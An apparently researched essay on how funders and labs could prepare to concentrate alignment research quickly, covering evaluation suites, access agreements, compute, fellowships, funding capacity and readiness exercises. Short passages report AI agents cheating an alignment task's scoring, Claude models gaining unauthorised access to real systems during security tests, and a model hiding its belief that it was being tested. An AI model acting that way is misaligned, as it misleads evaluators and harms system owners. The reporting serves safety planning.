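| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. The other differences were small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, and only three individual tasks differed significantly. METR concluded that switching systems explained little of the change in horizons between the two versions of its suite. It could show this only because both systems still worked. An organisation with its own software should therefore switch before the trigger, while it has time to run both side by side.

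A shared format saves more work as the number of teams grows. Five new teams that each have to learn four suites in four different formats face 20 separate setups. A shared format reduces this to nine tasks, because the four suites are converted in advance and each of the five teams learns one framework. Recruits who have already used the framework need even less time.

However, a mistake in the shared software can affect every team's results at once. Teams can limit this risk by recording which version they used and checking the most important results with a separate scoring program. A shared format also doesn't remove all the work of testing a new model. METR still has to set up access controls for unreleased models and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the software that connects to them.

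### Access agreements and limits on publishing

Two recent sets of agreements show what access outside researchers can get from AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. According to its announcement, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced that it would admit assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz cautiously calls this "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

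METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed staff and saw data on training and internal test scores, including scores for three models better than any the public has used. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR said Anthropic had shared a lot more than METR expected.

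Readers of the report learned much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether a finding depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research.

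If the trigger for concentrating research on one approach depends on evidence from inside a company, the agreement should name in advance a simple conclusion that assessors may always publish, such as whether a method passed an agreed test. Redactions would then be less likely to delay the decision to concentrate, but they would still slow the research that follows, because other teams need to read the results to build on them.

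Evaluators also have limited bargaining power. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide whether to grant access, and that the new arrangement leaves evaluators far less independent than bank examiners. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR takes no money from the major AI companies but receives free computing credits from them in return for help with testing. An evaluator that relied on one company for both access and compute would find it hard to refuse a redaction.

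A new alignment team might need more access than these assessors have, such as permission to fine-tune a model or record its activations. An agreement made in advance could give researchers this access to each new frontier model within, say, two weeks of its first internal use. It should also specify how many people the company will admit at short notice, how long the company can delay a publication and how much warning it must give before ending the arrangement. Likely recruits can complete their security checks before the scale-up begins.

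### Reserving compute

Money set aside for compute may not be enough, because other buyers may want the same chips at the same time. Reserved capacity avoids this problem, and the funder can lend it to exploratory research until the trigger occurs. If the funder reserves too much or too early, it pays for chips that stand idle or go out of date.

The reservation should cover AI assistants as well as experiments. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At that rate, a hundred newcomers would use $4.8 million worth in 20 working days. A budget based on the previous year's usage could run out within weeks.

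Much of the compute for alignment research will have to come from AI companies, where it competes with other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In this model, as in Gan's model of deadlines, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. If the company moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, the chance falls to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

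Gan favours buying safety knowledge early because it reduces every later risk. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the 75% risk is spread evenly over 18 months, which means a monthly hazard of 0.077, and that one discovery cuts all later hazard by a third. If researchers make it after three months, the total hazard is

0.077 × (3 + 15 × 2/3) ≈ 1.00,

and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1.00), or about 63%. If they make it after 12 months, the total is 0.077 × (12 + 6 × 2/3) ≈ 1.23 and the chance is about 71%. The hazard in Gan's own model rises as AI becomes more capable, so an early start gains less than in this example. There is a second reason to start early, which is that compute becomes more valuable to customers as models improve, so taking it from them later costs them more.

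The model treats safety knowledge as a single stock, with no competing agendas. Early research on an agenda that later fails would give much less protection, so the argument is strongest for work that several agendas can use. Another of Gan's results better supports securing compute first and choosing the agenda later. A company loses little by committing a constant share of its compute to safety before it knows how productive the research will be, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

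In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team for aligning systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

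The promise would have been modest even if OpenAI had kept it, because it was based on the compute the company had at the time. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20% of today's compute will be 5% of the total in a year and 1.25% in two. The promise also set no yearly schedule. A more useful commitment would set a minimum share for each month, specify who can use it, keep the compute available for alignment if the team breaks up, and let an outsider report whether the company complies.

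Staff numbers cannot replace this information. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The figure shows a real shift of effort, but it doesn't measure how much compute those people had.

### Whether a newcomer could start within a week

A full readiness exercise also tests managers and decisions, but a funder can check the materials for one agenda much more cheaply by asking a capable person from outside the team to run a small experiment. The person is likely to succeed within a week if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

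1. Does the newcomer already have an account, enough compute and permission to use a suitable model?
2. Can they reproduce a stored result on the first day by following the written instructions?
3. Has someone run the suite on a current frontier model in the past three months?
4. If it is a capability suite, did that model still fail enough items to leave room for improvement?
5. If it is an alignment suite, does it still detect a known flaw, and has anyone measured how often current models recognise the test?
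6. Do the instructions say which items the newcomer may use for development and which they must leave alone?
7. Does the budget cover the experiment, the AI assistants and at least one repeat?
8. Will a named person answer questions within a day?
9. May the newcomer share the results with other teams?

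## Training people and enlarging the capacity to use money

An expert who answers one newcomer's questions within a day gives up very little time. If twenty newcomers arrive in the same month, answering them may take up most of the expert's working day and slow their own research. Hiring and training therefore often determine how quickly a programme can grow. Even if money arrives overnight, recruiting takes months, and training takes time from the few people the larger programme most depends on.

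### Brooks's law

The computer scientist Fred Brooks described this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book on managing software projects. Brooks's law, which he admitted was a gross oversimplification, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers. Someone has to divide the task again, which wastes some of the work already done. Coordination also gets harder, because if everyone must keep in touch with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Growing a team from five people to 50 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 1,225.

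In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a job that should take 12 person-months, but the work planned for the first month takes two months. That leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two keep working. Seven person-months of work then remain, with one month left. Five people would need 1.4 months even if redividing the work took no time. Brooks expected the redivision and extra testing to cancel any remaining gain, so that the job would finish no earlier than if the manager had added nobody.

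Alignment research may lose less time to coordination than software projects do, because people working on separate subproblems need less contact than people writing parts of one program. But training newcomers would still slow the work. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a literature review, likewise reports that newcomers need significant time before they work at their best, and that senior developers get less done while they mentor.

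A small example shows how this limits late concentration. Suppose an agenda has ten experts, who can each spend up to half their time supervising. For the first four months, a newcomer takes up a fifth of an expert's time and produces nothing useful. After that, the newcomer takes up a tenth of an expert's time and produces half as much as an expert. The experts can therefore train 25 people at once. In the table, one unit of research output is what one full-time expert would produce.

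| Period | Experts' output | Newcomers' output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomers arrive | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Months 1–4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| From month 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 |

The agenda loses 20 expert-months of research during training and then gains 10 a month, so it breaks even after six months. If developers need the results sooner than that, the agenda would do better without the newcomers.

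The experts also can't keep training 25 people every four months, because the first group still takes up half their supervision time. They have room for 12 people in the second round and six in the third, for a total of 43 after a year. The total can never pass 50 unless some of the newcomers become supervisors themselves, so money alone won't let a funder add 300 people to this agenda.

Absorptive capacity is the rate at which a field can turn new money and people into useful research. Here the number of supervisors determines that rate, so doubling the number of experts before the trigger would roughly double every figure in the example. Good written instructions would also help, because each newcomer would need less of an expert's time.

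### The field and its training programmes

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, at roughly 70 organisations. This count relies on staff pages and guesswork, and earlier versions missed people. It also covers more than alignment, so the number who could lead a large programme on one agenda must be far smaller. The workforce has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, and at that rate it takes more than three and a half years to double.

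Many more people want to join. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may complete AI safety fellowships of all kinds in 2026. One of the best known is MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks. It has 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, according to MATS Research's *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. Fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of support, and more than 80% of those who apply receive it.

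The four-month Anthropic Fellows programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic says more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. A company that uses its own researchers as mentors can evidently expand training quickly.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend and compute for one fellow | $43,200, plus housing, food and travel | About $125,000 |
| Recent intake | About 120 in summer 2026 | More than 200 since early 2025 |
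| What became of fellows | 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in the field | More than 35% joined Anthropic full-time, and more than 65% published work from the fellowship |

The MATS costs come from its plans for summer 2027. The Anthropic figure adds about $15,000 a month for compute to the weekly stipend of $3,850 reported in Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Neither includes the mentors' time, which may be the largest cost.

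MATS gave a slightly higher figure, reporting when it had 446 alumni that about 80% were working in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, also found about 80%, though its author treats the number as only a rough indication. It is unclear how many of them would have joined the field anyway. More than 10% went on to another fellowship, which suggests that some trained people cannot find a job.

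Applications for the MATS winter programme closed on 6 September 2026, and the fellowship runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. From the application deadline to the end of the fellowship is 216 days, or about seven months, close to the eight months for recruiting and training in the invented unprepared programme. Because 135 of the 216 days pass before the fellowship begins, choosing people in advance could save more time than shortening the course.

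MATS has already done some of this selection. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026. Mentors chose from about 600 of the applicants, and about 120 received offers. If the other 480 agreed, MATS could keep their assessments on file and contact them when the trigger occurs. Mentors would still be scarce, since the programme had about 100 of them for 120 fellows. At that ratio, 300 newcomers would need 250 mentors, or more than 40% of the 2025 workforce.

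MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They cited better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Successful alumni were more likely to respond, but the answers suggest that much of the programme's value lies in showing employers who is good. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who trusted a recommendation from a researcher they knew more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Some wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship. A funder could run such trials now and have a list of vetted people ready once evidence favours one approach.

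### Three ways to hold people ready

**Broadly trained researchers** can run experiments on several agendas and switch between them. They cost little to hold in reserve because they do useful research in the meantime. The extra cost is keeping them familiar with a second agenda, which comes to about $42,000 a year for a researcher who costs $250,000 a year and spends two months of it practising. Each large fellowship cohort can add a hundred or so of these researchers. MATS Research found that most employers currently want such people, who can quickly carry out experiments on an established agenda. The same skill would make them useful after a trigger, but they would help little with agent foundations.

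**An expert core** is a handful of people who know one agenda thoroughly and can supervise others. Five experts on each of five agendas, at $300,000 each, would cost $7.5 million a year. This group grows most slowly. The MATS Residency, announced in August 2026, gives researchers 6 to 24 months to pursue their own agendas and takes at most 30 people a year across all subjects. One of its tracks offers two-year staff positions, which would suit members of an expert core. Experts on the agendas that are not chosen would still be useful, because they could retrain faster than a recent graduate and might soon supervise others.

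**Specialists from other fields** can keep their present jobs until the trigger. Paying 200 of them $15,000 each for two weeks of practice a year would cost $3 million annually. A funder could recruit them within months, particularly by offering well-defined subproblems, but they may be slow to become productive. The Residency gives experienced people 6 to 24 months to redirect their work towards AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. They came from fields such as law, policy and operations, so a physicist with a clear research problem might find it easier. Anthropic says that physicists, mathematicians and cybersecurity specialists have done well as fellows without any background in machine learning.

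| Reserve | Invented yearly cost | Growth before the trigger | Likely delay after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 broadly trained researchers | $4.2 million extra | About a hundred per large cohort | Weeks |
| 25 experts, five per agenda | $7.5 million | A few dozen a year at most | None on their own agenda |
| 200 outside specialists | $3 million | Hundreds within a year | Months, unless the subproblem is close to their own work |

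Funders should pay for the expert cores first, because both of the other groups need their supervision. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, five experts could take in only 12 untrained people in the first four months. A researcher who has already practised on the agenda should need much less help, so funders should next pay for broad training with some practice on the most likely agendas. Outside specialists are worth adding where an agenda has problems that match an existing discipline, such as complexity theory for debate.

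MATS Research found that some large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal limits on headcount kept them from hiring. A company could agree in advance to lift these limits when the trigger occurs.

### How fast the field could use a large inflow of money

In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) modelled how much new charitable money might reach AI safety by 2035 and how much of it the field could use. The money would come from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. For each source, Chuzeville estimated what the holding is worth, when its owners can sell, how much they give away each year and what share goes to AI safety in a strict sense. Chuzeville separately estimated how much the field could spend responsibly, adjusting for the supply of talent.

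| | Value of the holding | Yearly giving to strict AI safety from 2028 | Giving as a share of the holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $221.5 billion | $3.17 billion | 1.4% |
| Anthropic founders | $78.3 billion | $3.68 billion | 4.7% |

In the base case, the money available rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.41 billion in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays nearly flat. The 2028 amount is 31 times the 2025 level, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year, about four times the 2025 level. Unused money accumulates to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and capacity catches up in 2033. By 2035 the field could use $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what is available.

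Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. A simplified version shows which assumptions matter most. It keeps the model's figures for 2028 and lets capacity grow by 50% a year, close to the model's implied average from 2028 to 2035.

| Assumption | Year capacity catches up | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows 50% a year | 2033 | $22 billion |
| Capacity doubles every year | 2031 | $14 billion |
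| Capacity grows 30% a year | 2036 | $33 billion |
| Capacity grows 21% a year | 2039 | $44 billion |
| Money arrives in five equal steps from 2028 to 2032 | 2033 | $8 billion |
| Only the Anthropic founders give | 2032 | $7 billion |
| Only the OpenAI Foundation gives | 2032 | $5 billion |

The catch-up date depends mainly on how fast capacity grows. The 21% row uses the past growth rate of the technical workforce, which is less than half the rate required in the model. Spending can grow faster than staff if each researcher uses more compute, but only within limits. Even reaching the $0.92 billion for 2028 looks difficult. With 21% growth, the workforce would be only 1.8 times its 2025 size by then, so spending per person would have to more than double.

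The size of the backlog depends just as much on when the money arrives. Both sources start paying on a large scale in 2028, and both depend on the value of AI companies, so a fall in that market would probably reduce both. *We need unhobbled donors* expects the money to arrive slowly and unevenly, and urges smaller donors to give early. Fortune has since reported that Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which makes the founders' money more likely to arrive but doesn't show how soon they will give it away. Still, either source alone would supply more than 14 times the 2025 level of funding, so the conclusion that money would exceed the capacity to use it in 2028 is much more reliable than the $20 billion figure.

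If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think likely, most of this money will come too late for a strategy of late concentration. Preparation can start without it, because the three reserves described above would together cost less than $15 million a year, about 7% of what the field received in 2025. Two donors whose wealth comes from AI companies would supply nearly all the new money, so their preferences could determine which agenda the field concentrates on.

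### Grantmakers, researchers or the way money is given

Good recent evidence supports the view that grantmakers are the bottleneck. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in size over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team judged that impact per dollar stayed about the same, so it had evidently been missing good projects because it had too few people to assess them.

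But this bottleneck should be relatively easy to ease. In 2025, three of the team's investigators evaluated the $140 million, or about $47 million each. At that rate, about 150 investigators could handle $6.84 billion. That is a few times the present number of grantmakers, while the number of researchers who could use the money well would have to grow by a much larger factor.

MATS Research's interviews suggest that senior researchers are the scarcer resource. Even organisations with money could not take on many juniors, so they hired people who needed little supervision. tilmanr objects in *tilmanr's shortform* that the field lacks money for paid positions, so larger training programmes would produce people with no jobs to go to. Both may be right, since a junior researcher needs a salary and a supervisor, and a large donation provides only the salary.

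Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* argues that the main shortage would be of founders and managers able to oversee a whole subfield. The Counterfactual also doubts that expanding existing fellowships and research groups would use so much money. New organisations would add supervisors only if they recruited from outside the field, since a senior researcher who leaves to found a nonprofit stops supervising people in their old job.

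Another objection to grants is that someone has to choose every recipient beforehand, whereas anyone can compete for a prize. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private spaceflight, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Prizes could work well for a proof or a tool with a measurable target. They are much less suitable for showing that a method makes advanced AI safe, because judges have no agreed test for that. Prizes also postpone the work of evaluation until the entries are in.

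The order in which these shortages appear matters more than which one is worst. In 2025, another grantmaker could still find good projects to fund, but with 30 times the money, they would soon run out of teams able to supervise more people. A funder preparing for a trigger should therefore hire a few grantmakers soon and put most of the remaining effort into training supervisors, which takes longer.

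### If AI agents supply most of the added labour

AI agents could relieve the shortage of junior researchers without any recruitment. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 researched how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Each copy had a workspace, a vague starting direction and access to a shared forum. The score runs from 0, if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, to 1, if it reaches its full ability. The agents reached 0.97, far ahead of human researchers, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026). They also found ways to cheat the scoring, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

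In August, Anthropic used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix flaws such as deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks in other models, one flaw at a time. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026) puts the cost at about $4 an hour per agent, excluding the cost of training the models under study, compared with $150 for a human researcher. It mainly argues that ideas have become easy to propose and that the capacity to evaluate them is now scarce. Anthropic chose problems that a benchmark could score, and warned that automation is more dangerous where people have to judge the work, because they may miss the agents' mistakes.

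Supervision therefore limits the use of AI agents too, since people have to check their results. Suppose 100 agents work around the clock and each produces a result every ten hours, for a total of 1,680 results a week. If each result takes an hour to check and one person can check 30 a week, checking them all takes 56 people. If a reliable benchmark first rejects 95% of the results, 84 remain and three people are enough. Agents thus expand capacity most for agendas with good automatic tests, and a funder who expects to rely on agents should spend more on evaluation suites. However, an agenda may look productive only because its results are easy to score.

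People would still have to decide which questions matter, notice when a score has stopped measuring what it should, and judge work that has no benchmark. Most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected people who create new research approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. They also expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. These interviews took place in late 2025, before the agent experiments, and nobody has formally checked how accurate hiring managers' earlier predictions were.

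The interviews also suggested that AI tools help senior engineers more than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing. This weakens the case for training juniors. In the example with ten experts, suppose agents triple what an expert produces but raise a newcomer's output by only half. Training 25 people then means giving up 60 expert-months of research instead of 20. After training, total output is 41.25 a month, compared with 30 without the newcomers, so the agenda breaks even after more than nine months instead of six.

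People who start training now may finish too late to help. A fellow who joins MATS in January 2027 and takes the extension will finish between October 2027 and April 2028. If the response window closes in 2027, the fellow's mentor would probably contribute more by checking agents' work than by training the fellow. But if the window lasts several years, a field that stopped training juniors would have too few people able to do that checking.

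Because the date is so uncertain, it seems reasonable to keep training juniors, but fewer of them, and to change what they learn. A trainee could spend less time writing code and more time reviewing studies by AI agents, including some in which the mentor has planted mistakes. The mentor would quickly see who can find the mistakes. Trainees who do well could start reviewing real results within weeks, which would give the mentor back some time long before the fellowship ends.

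## Testing readiness and starting the expansion

Finding the planted mistakes in a study shows that one trainee is ready. A funder also needs to know whether the plan, model access, software and people work together, because they can fail in combination even if each passes its own check. The most direct way to find out is to give everything to people who have never seen it and time them.

### Running the exercise

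In a readiness exercise, the funder gives a prepared plan to perhaps four people from outside the agenda and measures the time to their first valid result. A result is valid if it is correct and a referee can reproduce it from the team's files. Downloading the model or completing a run doesn't count. To check correctness, the referee must know the answer, and the team must not. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, mentions a suitable task in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who did not know the goal practised extracting it. A reserved model organism would serve the same purpose in a readiness exercise.

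Someone also logs each day that a blockage holds up the whole team, and its cause. The broadly trained researchers held in reserve are good candidates for the team, since they need practice on a second agenda anyway. Each exercise needs a new team, because the previous team already knows where the problems are. At salaries of $250,000 a year, four people for three weeks cost about $58,000.

The pass marks should follow from the critical path. If the funder's schedule assumes that research starts within three weeks of the trigger, the team has 15 working days to produce its result. The funder might also limit the delay from any single cause to five days, and the team's use of the agenda's experts to 15 hours. Here is an invented record of three exercises on one plan.

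| Working days spent on | January | July | The next January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for model access | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Missing or broken code and data | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Waiting for answers from experts | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Waiting for someone to approve compute | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The research itself | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **35** | **19** | **14** |
| Hours of experts' time | 46 | 21 | 12 |
| Result | Fail | Fail | Pass |

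In the first exercise, the team did research on only nine of the 35 days. The funder then signed a standing access agreement and had the instructions rewritten, but gave nobody authority to approve compute, so the team again lost four days waiting for approval in July. In the third exercise, the code caused more trouble than before because developers had released a new base model that the old software could not load. The plan still passed, but problems like this are why the funder should repeat the exercise every six months, and after a major model release or the departure of a key person.

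The expert time each team needs adds up when many teams start at once. If 25 such teams start together and five experts have a combined 100 hours a week available, the experts would need three weeks to give each team 12 hours, and more than 11 weeks to give each team 46.

A single pass is weak evidence of readiness. Even if only 70% of teams could start on time with a given plan, three teams in a row would all pass about a third of the time. A failure is more useful because the log shows what to fix.

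Decision-makers need their own exercise. A funder could give them an invented file of mixed evidence and ask for a decision within a week. The UK government already examines its readiness for emergencies in a National Capabilities Assessment. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the 2026 assessment covered all 23 response capabilities and was the first to use a red team to look for weaknesses.

Real projects can also show what delays research. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the access they will get, including to training checkpoints and conversations with staff. They are there to assess the claims, but a log of what delayed their first result would also help anyone preparing a larger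 programme.

Anthropic had a less planned test in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work by 31 August. So a large company can reassign that many people quickly, at least to work close to their own. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes these incidents and a similar one at UK AISI partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It is much less clear what 150 product engineers could have done about those problems in their first month.

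### Keeping a stock or rebuilding it

Each prepared item needs an owner, a deputy and a date for its next check. The owner keeps the item working, but someone else should decide whether to drop it, because few people will choose to end their own project.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers a format for the records. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the participants in the company's public reward programme combined. The entry gives a target date of 1 January 2027, the comparison that would determine success, and the company's "moderate confidence" of achieving it. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October and took it off the roadmap 13 days later. A register of prepared items should instead keep finished items on the list, because their upkeep begins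 when they are finished.

Whether upkeep is worth paying for depends mainly on how likely anyone is to need the item. Suppose a funder has a stock of model organisms. Keeping it current costs $200,000 a year. Maintaining only the recipe costs $40,000 a year, but rebuilding the stock after the trigger then costs $300,000 and takes six weeks. If the funder keeps nothing, rebuilding costs $600,000 and takes ten weeks. If 100 people have to wait for the stock, their salaries cost about $0.5 million a week.

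Let q be the chance that the trigger occurs in a given year and that the chosen agenda needs the stock. The expected yearly cost of keeping only the recipe is then

$40,000 + q × ($300,000 + 6 × $500,000),

and the cost of keeping nothing is q × ($600,000 + 10 × $500,000).

| q | Keep the stock current | Keep the recipe | Keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **$200,000** | $370,000 | $560,000 |
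| 3% | $200,000 | **$139,000** | $168,000 |
| 1% | $200,000 | $73,000 | **$56,000** |

If the trigger has a 20% chance of occurring each year, a stock that serves half of the likely outcomes has a q of 10%. A stock that serves only agenda D from the earlier example, which has a 15% chance of winning, has a q of 3%. So the funder should keep the shared stock current and store only the recipe for agenda D's stock.

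Nearly all the cost of rebuilding is the salaries of people who are waiting. If the stock is not on the critical path, nobody waits, and keeping nothing is cheapest even at 10%. But if a delay would make the whole programme miss its deadline, salaries understate its cost. The funder should redo the calculation whenever an agenda's prospects change and after each exercise, which will show how long rebuilding really takes.

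### What to agree before the trigger

An if-then commitment specifies an observation and the action that must follow it. Mengesha and colleagues see its advantage as settling who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. They say its main weakness is that people can disagree about where a threshold should lie or whether events have crossed it. Such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. AI developers' published thresholds for dangerous capabilities differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

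Thresholds are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who would lose funding because of them. Once the evidence arrives, those people have a reason to look for faults in the measurement, and they will usually find some, because results seldom match the agreed wording exactly. For example, an agreement may refer to a method that "removes" deception, when the method makes deception 80% rarer.

A trigger for late concentration must therefore cover the difficult cases as well as the clear one. A hypothetical agreement might read as follows.

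| Matter | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Evidence | A method beats the best existing one on at least 12 of 16 reserved model organisms, and a second team gets the same result on 16 others |
| Unclear evidence | With 9 to 11 wins, the teams run one further test, already specified, within six weeks |
| Who decides | Five people with no job or grant in any candidate agenda, by majority, within 14 days |
| First move | 20% of the field's flexible money and compute within a month |
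| Second move | Up to 60% after three months, if the first results hold up |
| Reversal | The second move lapses after a year unless the deciders renew it, and the first lapses if the method fails on the next generation of models |
| Other agendas | They keep at least 15% throughout |

The second team is needed because the new method could win by luck. If the two methods are equally good and the organisms are independent, the new one has about a 3.8% chance of winning on 12 or more. If researchers test five such agendas this way, the chance that at least one reaches 12 wins by luck is about 18%.

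Moving in two steps makes the first decision less contentious, and it wastes little time because the chosen agenda would not have enough supervisors to take in everyone at once. The reversal clause puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is useful because hundreds of people will by then have an interest in continuing.

### How firmly AI companies have kept such rules

The best-known if-then commitment in AI did not last. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

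Anthropic (2026) replaced this on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which it said reinforced what had worked and improved the rest. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. A board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also conceded that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

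So the rule suffered from both problems that Mengesha and colleagues describe: unclear thresholds and pressure from rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. He reads the new version as a plan that the company can change at any time, although he thinks it matters that the chief executive, the board and others can veto a big advance at certain points. Anthropic lists three further versions by 26 May, whereas version 2.2 had lasted nine months.

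Anthropic still exercised restraint after dropping the rule. In November, Amodei announced a six-week training delay without any incident or binding threshold to trigger it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with safety progress by January. Discretion may have produced a slowdown that the old rule would not have required, but nobody outside the company could have planned for it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which leaves others to guess what would convince him.

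Amodei still supports thresholds. He wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Mathur reports that he considers voluntary commitments insufficient because one company's failure could put the public at risk. This suggests that he objects more to being the only one bound by thresholds than to thresholds themselves.

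A charity that funds research faces less of this pressure because it loses no customers to a rival when it moves grants from one agenda to another. Its promise to move them should be easier to keep than a company's promise to stop training. But a company that has promised to move engineers from products to alignment is in much the same position as Anthropic was in February. The first move should therefore rely as much as possible on outside money, compute paid for in advance and contracts with outside researchers. The signatories can still rewrite an agreement together, so they should include people who would object publicly.

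### Two laboratories that changed direction

Anthropic's interpretability team recently shifted its work based on evidence, though without an agreed trigger. Lindsey announced the new priorities on 3 December 2026, after the team had spent about a year moving from trying to explain networks fully to work that could help safety within 18 months. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

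Part of the evidence was that the old aim, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, had proved difficult. But much of it concerned the need for results. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor's. People who monitor models by reading their written reasoning will therefore catch less misbehaviour. Recent incidents had also left investigators wanting to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A trigger based only on each agenda's research progress would have left out both of these reasons for needing results.

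The team could keep a good deal, including the tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model describes a set of activations in writing, a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activations match the originals. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

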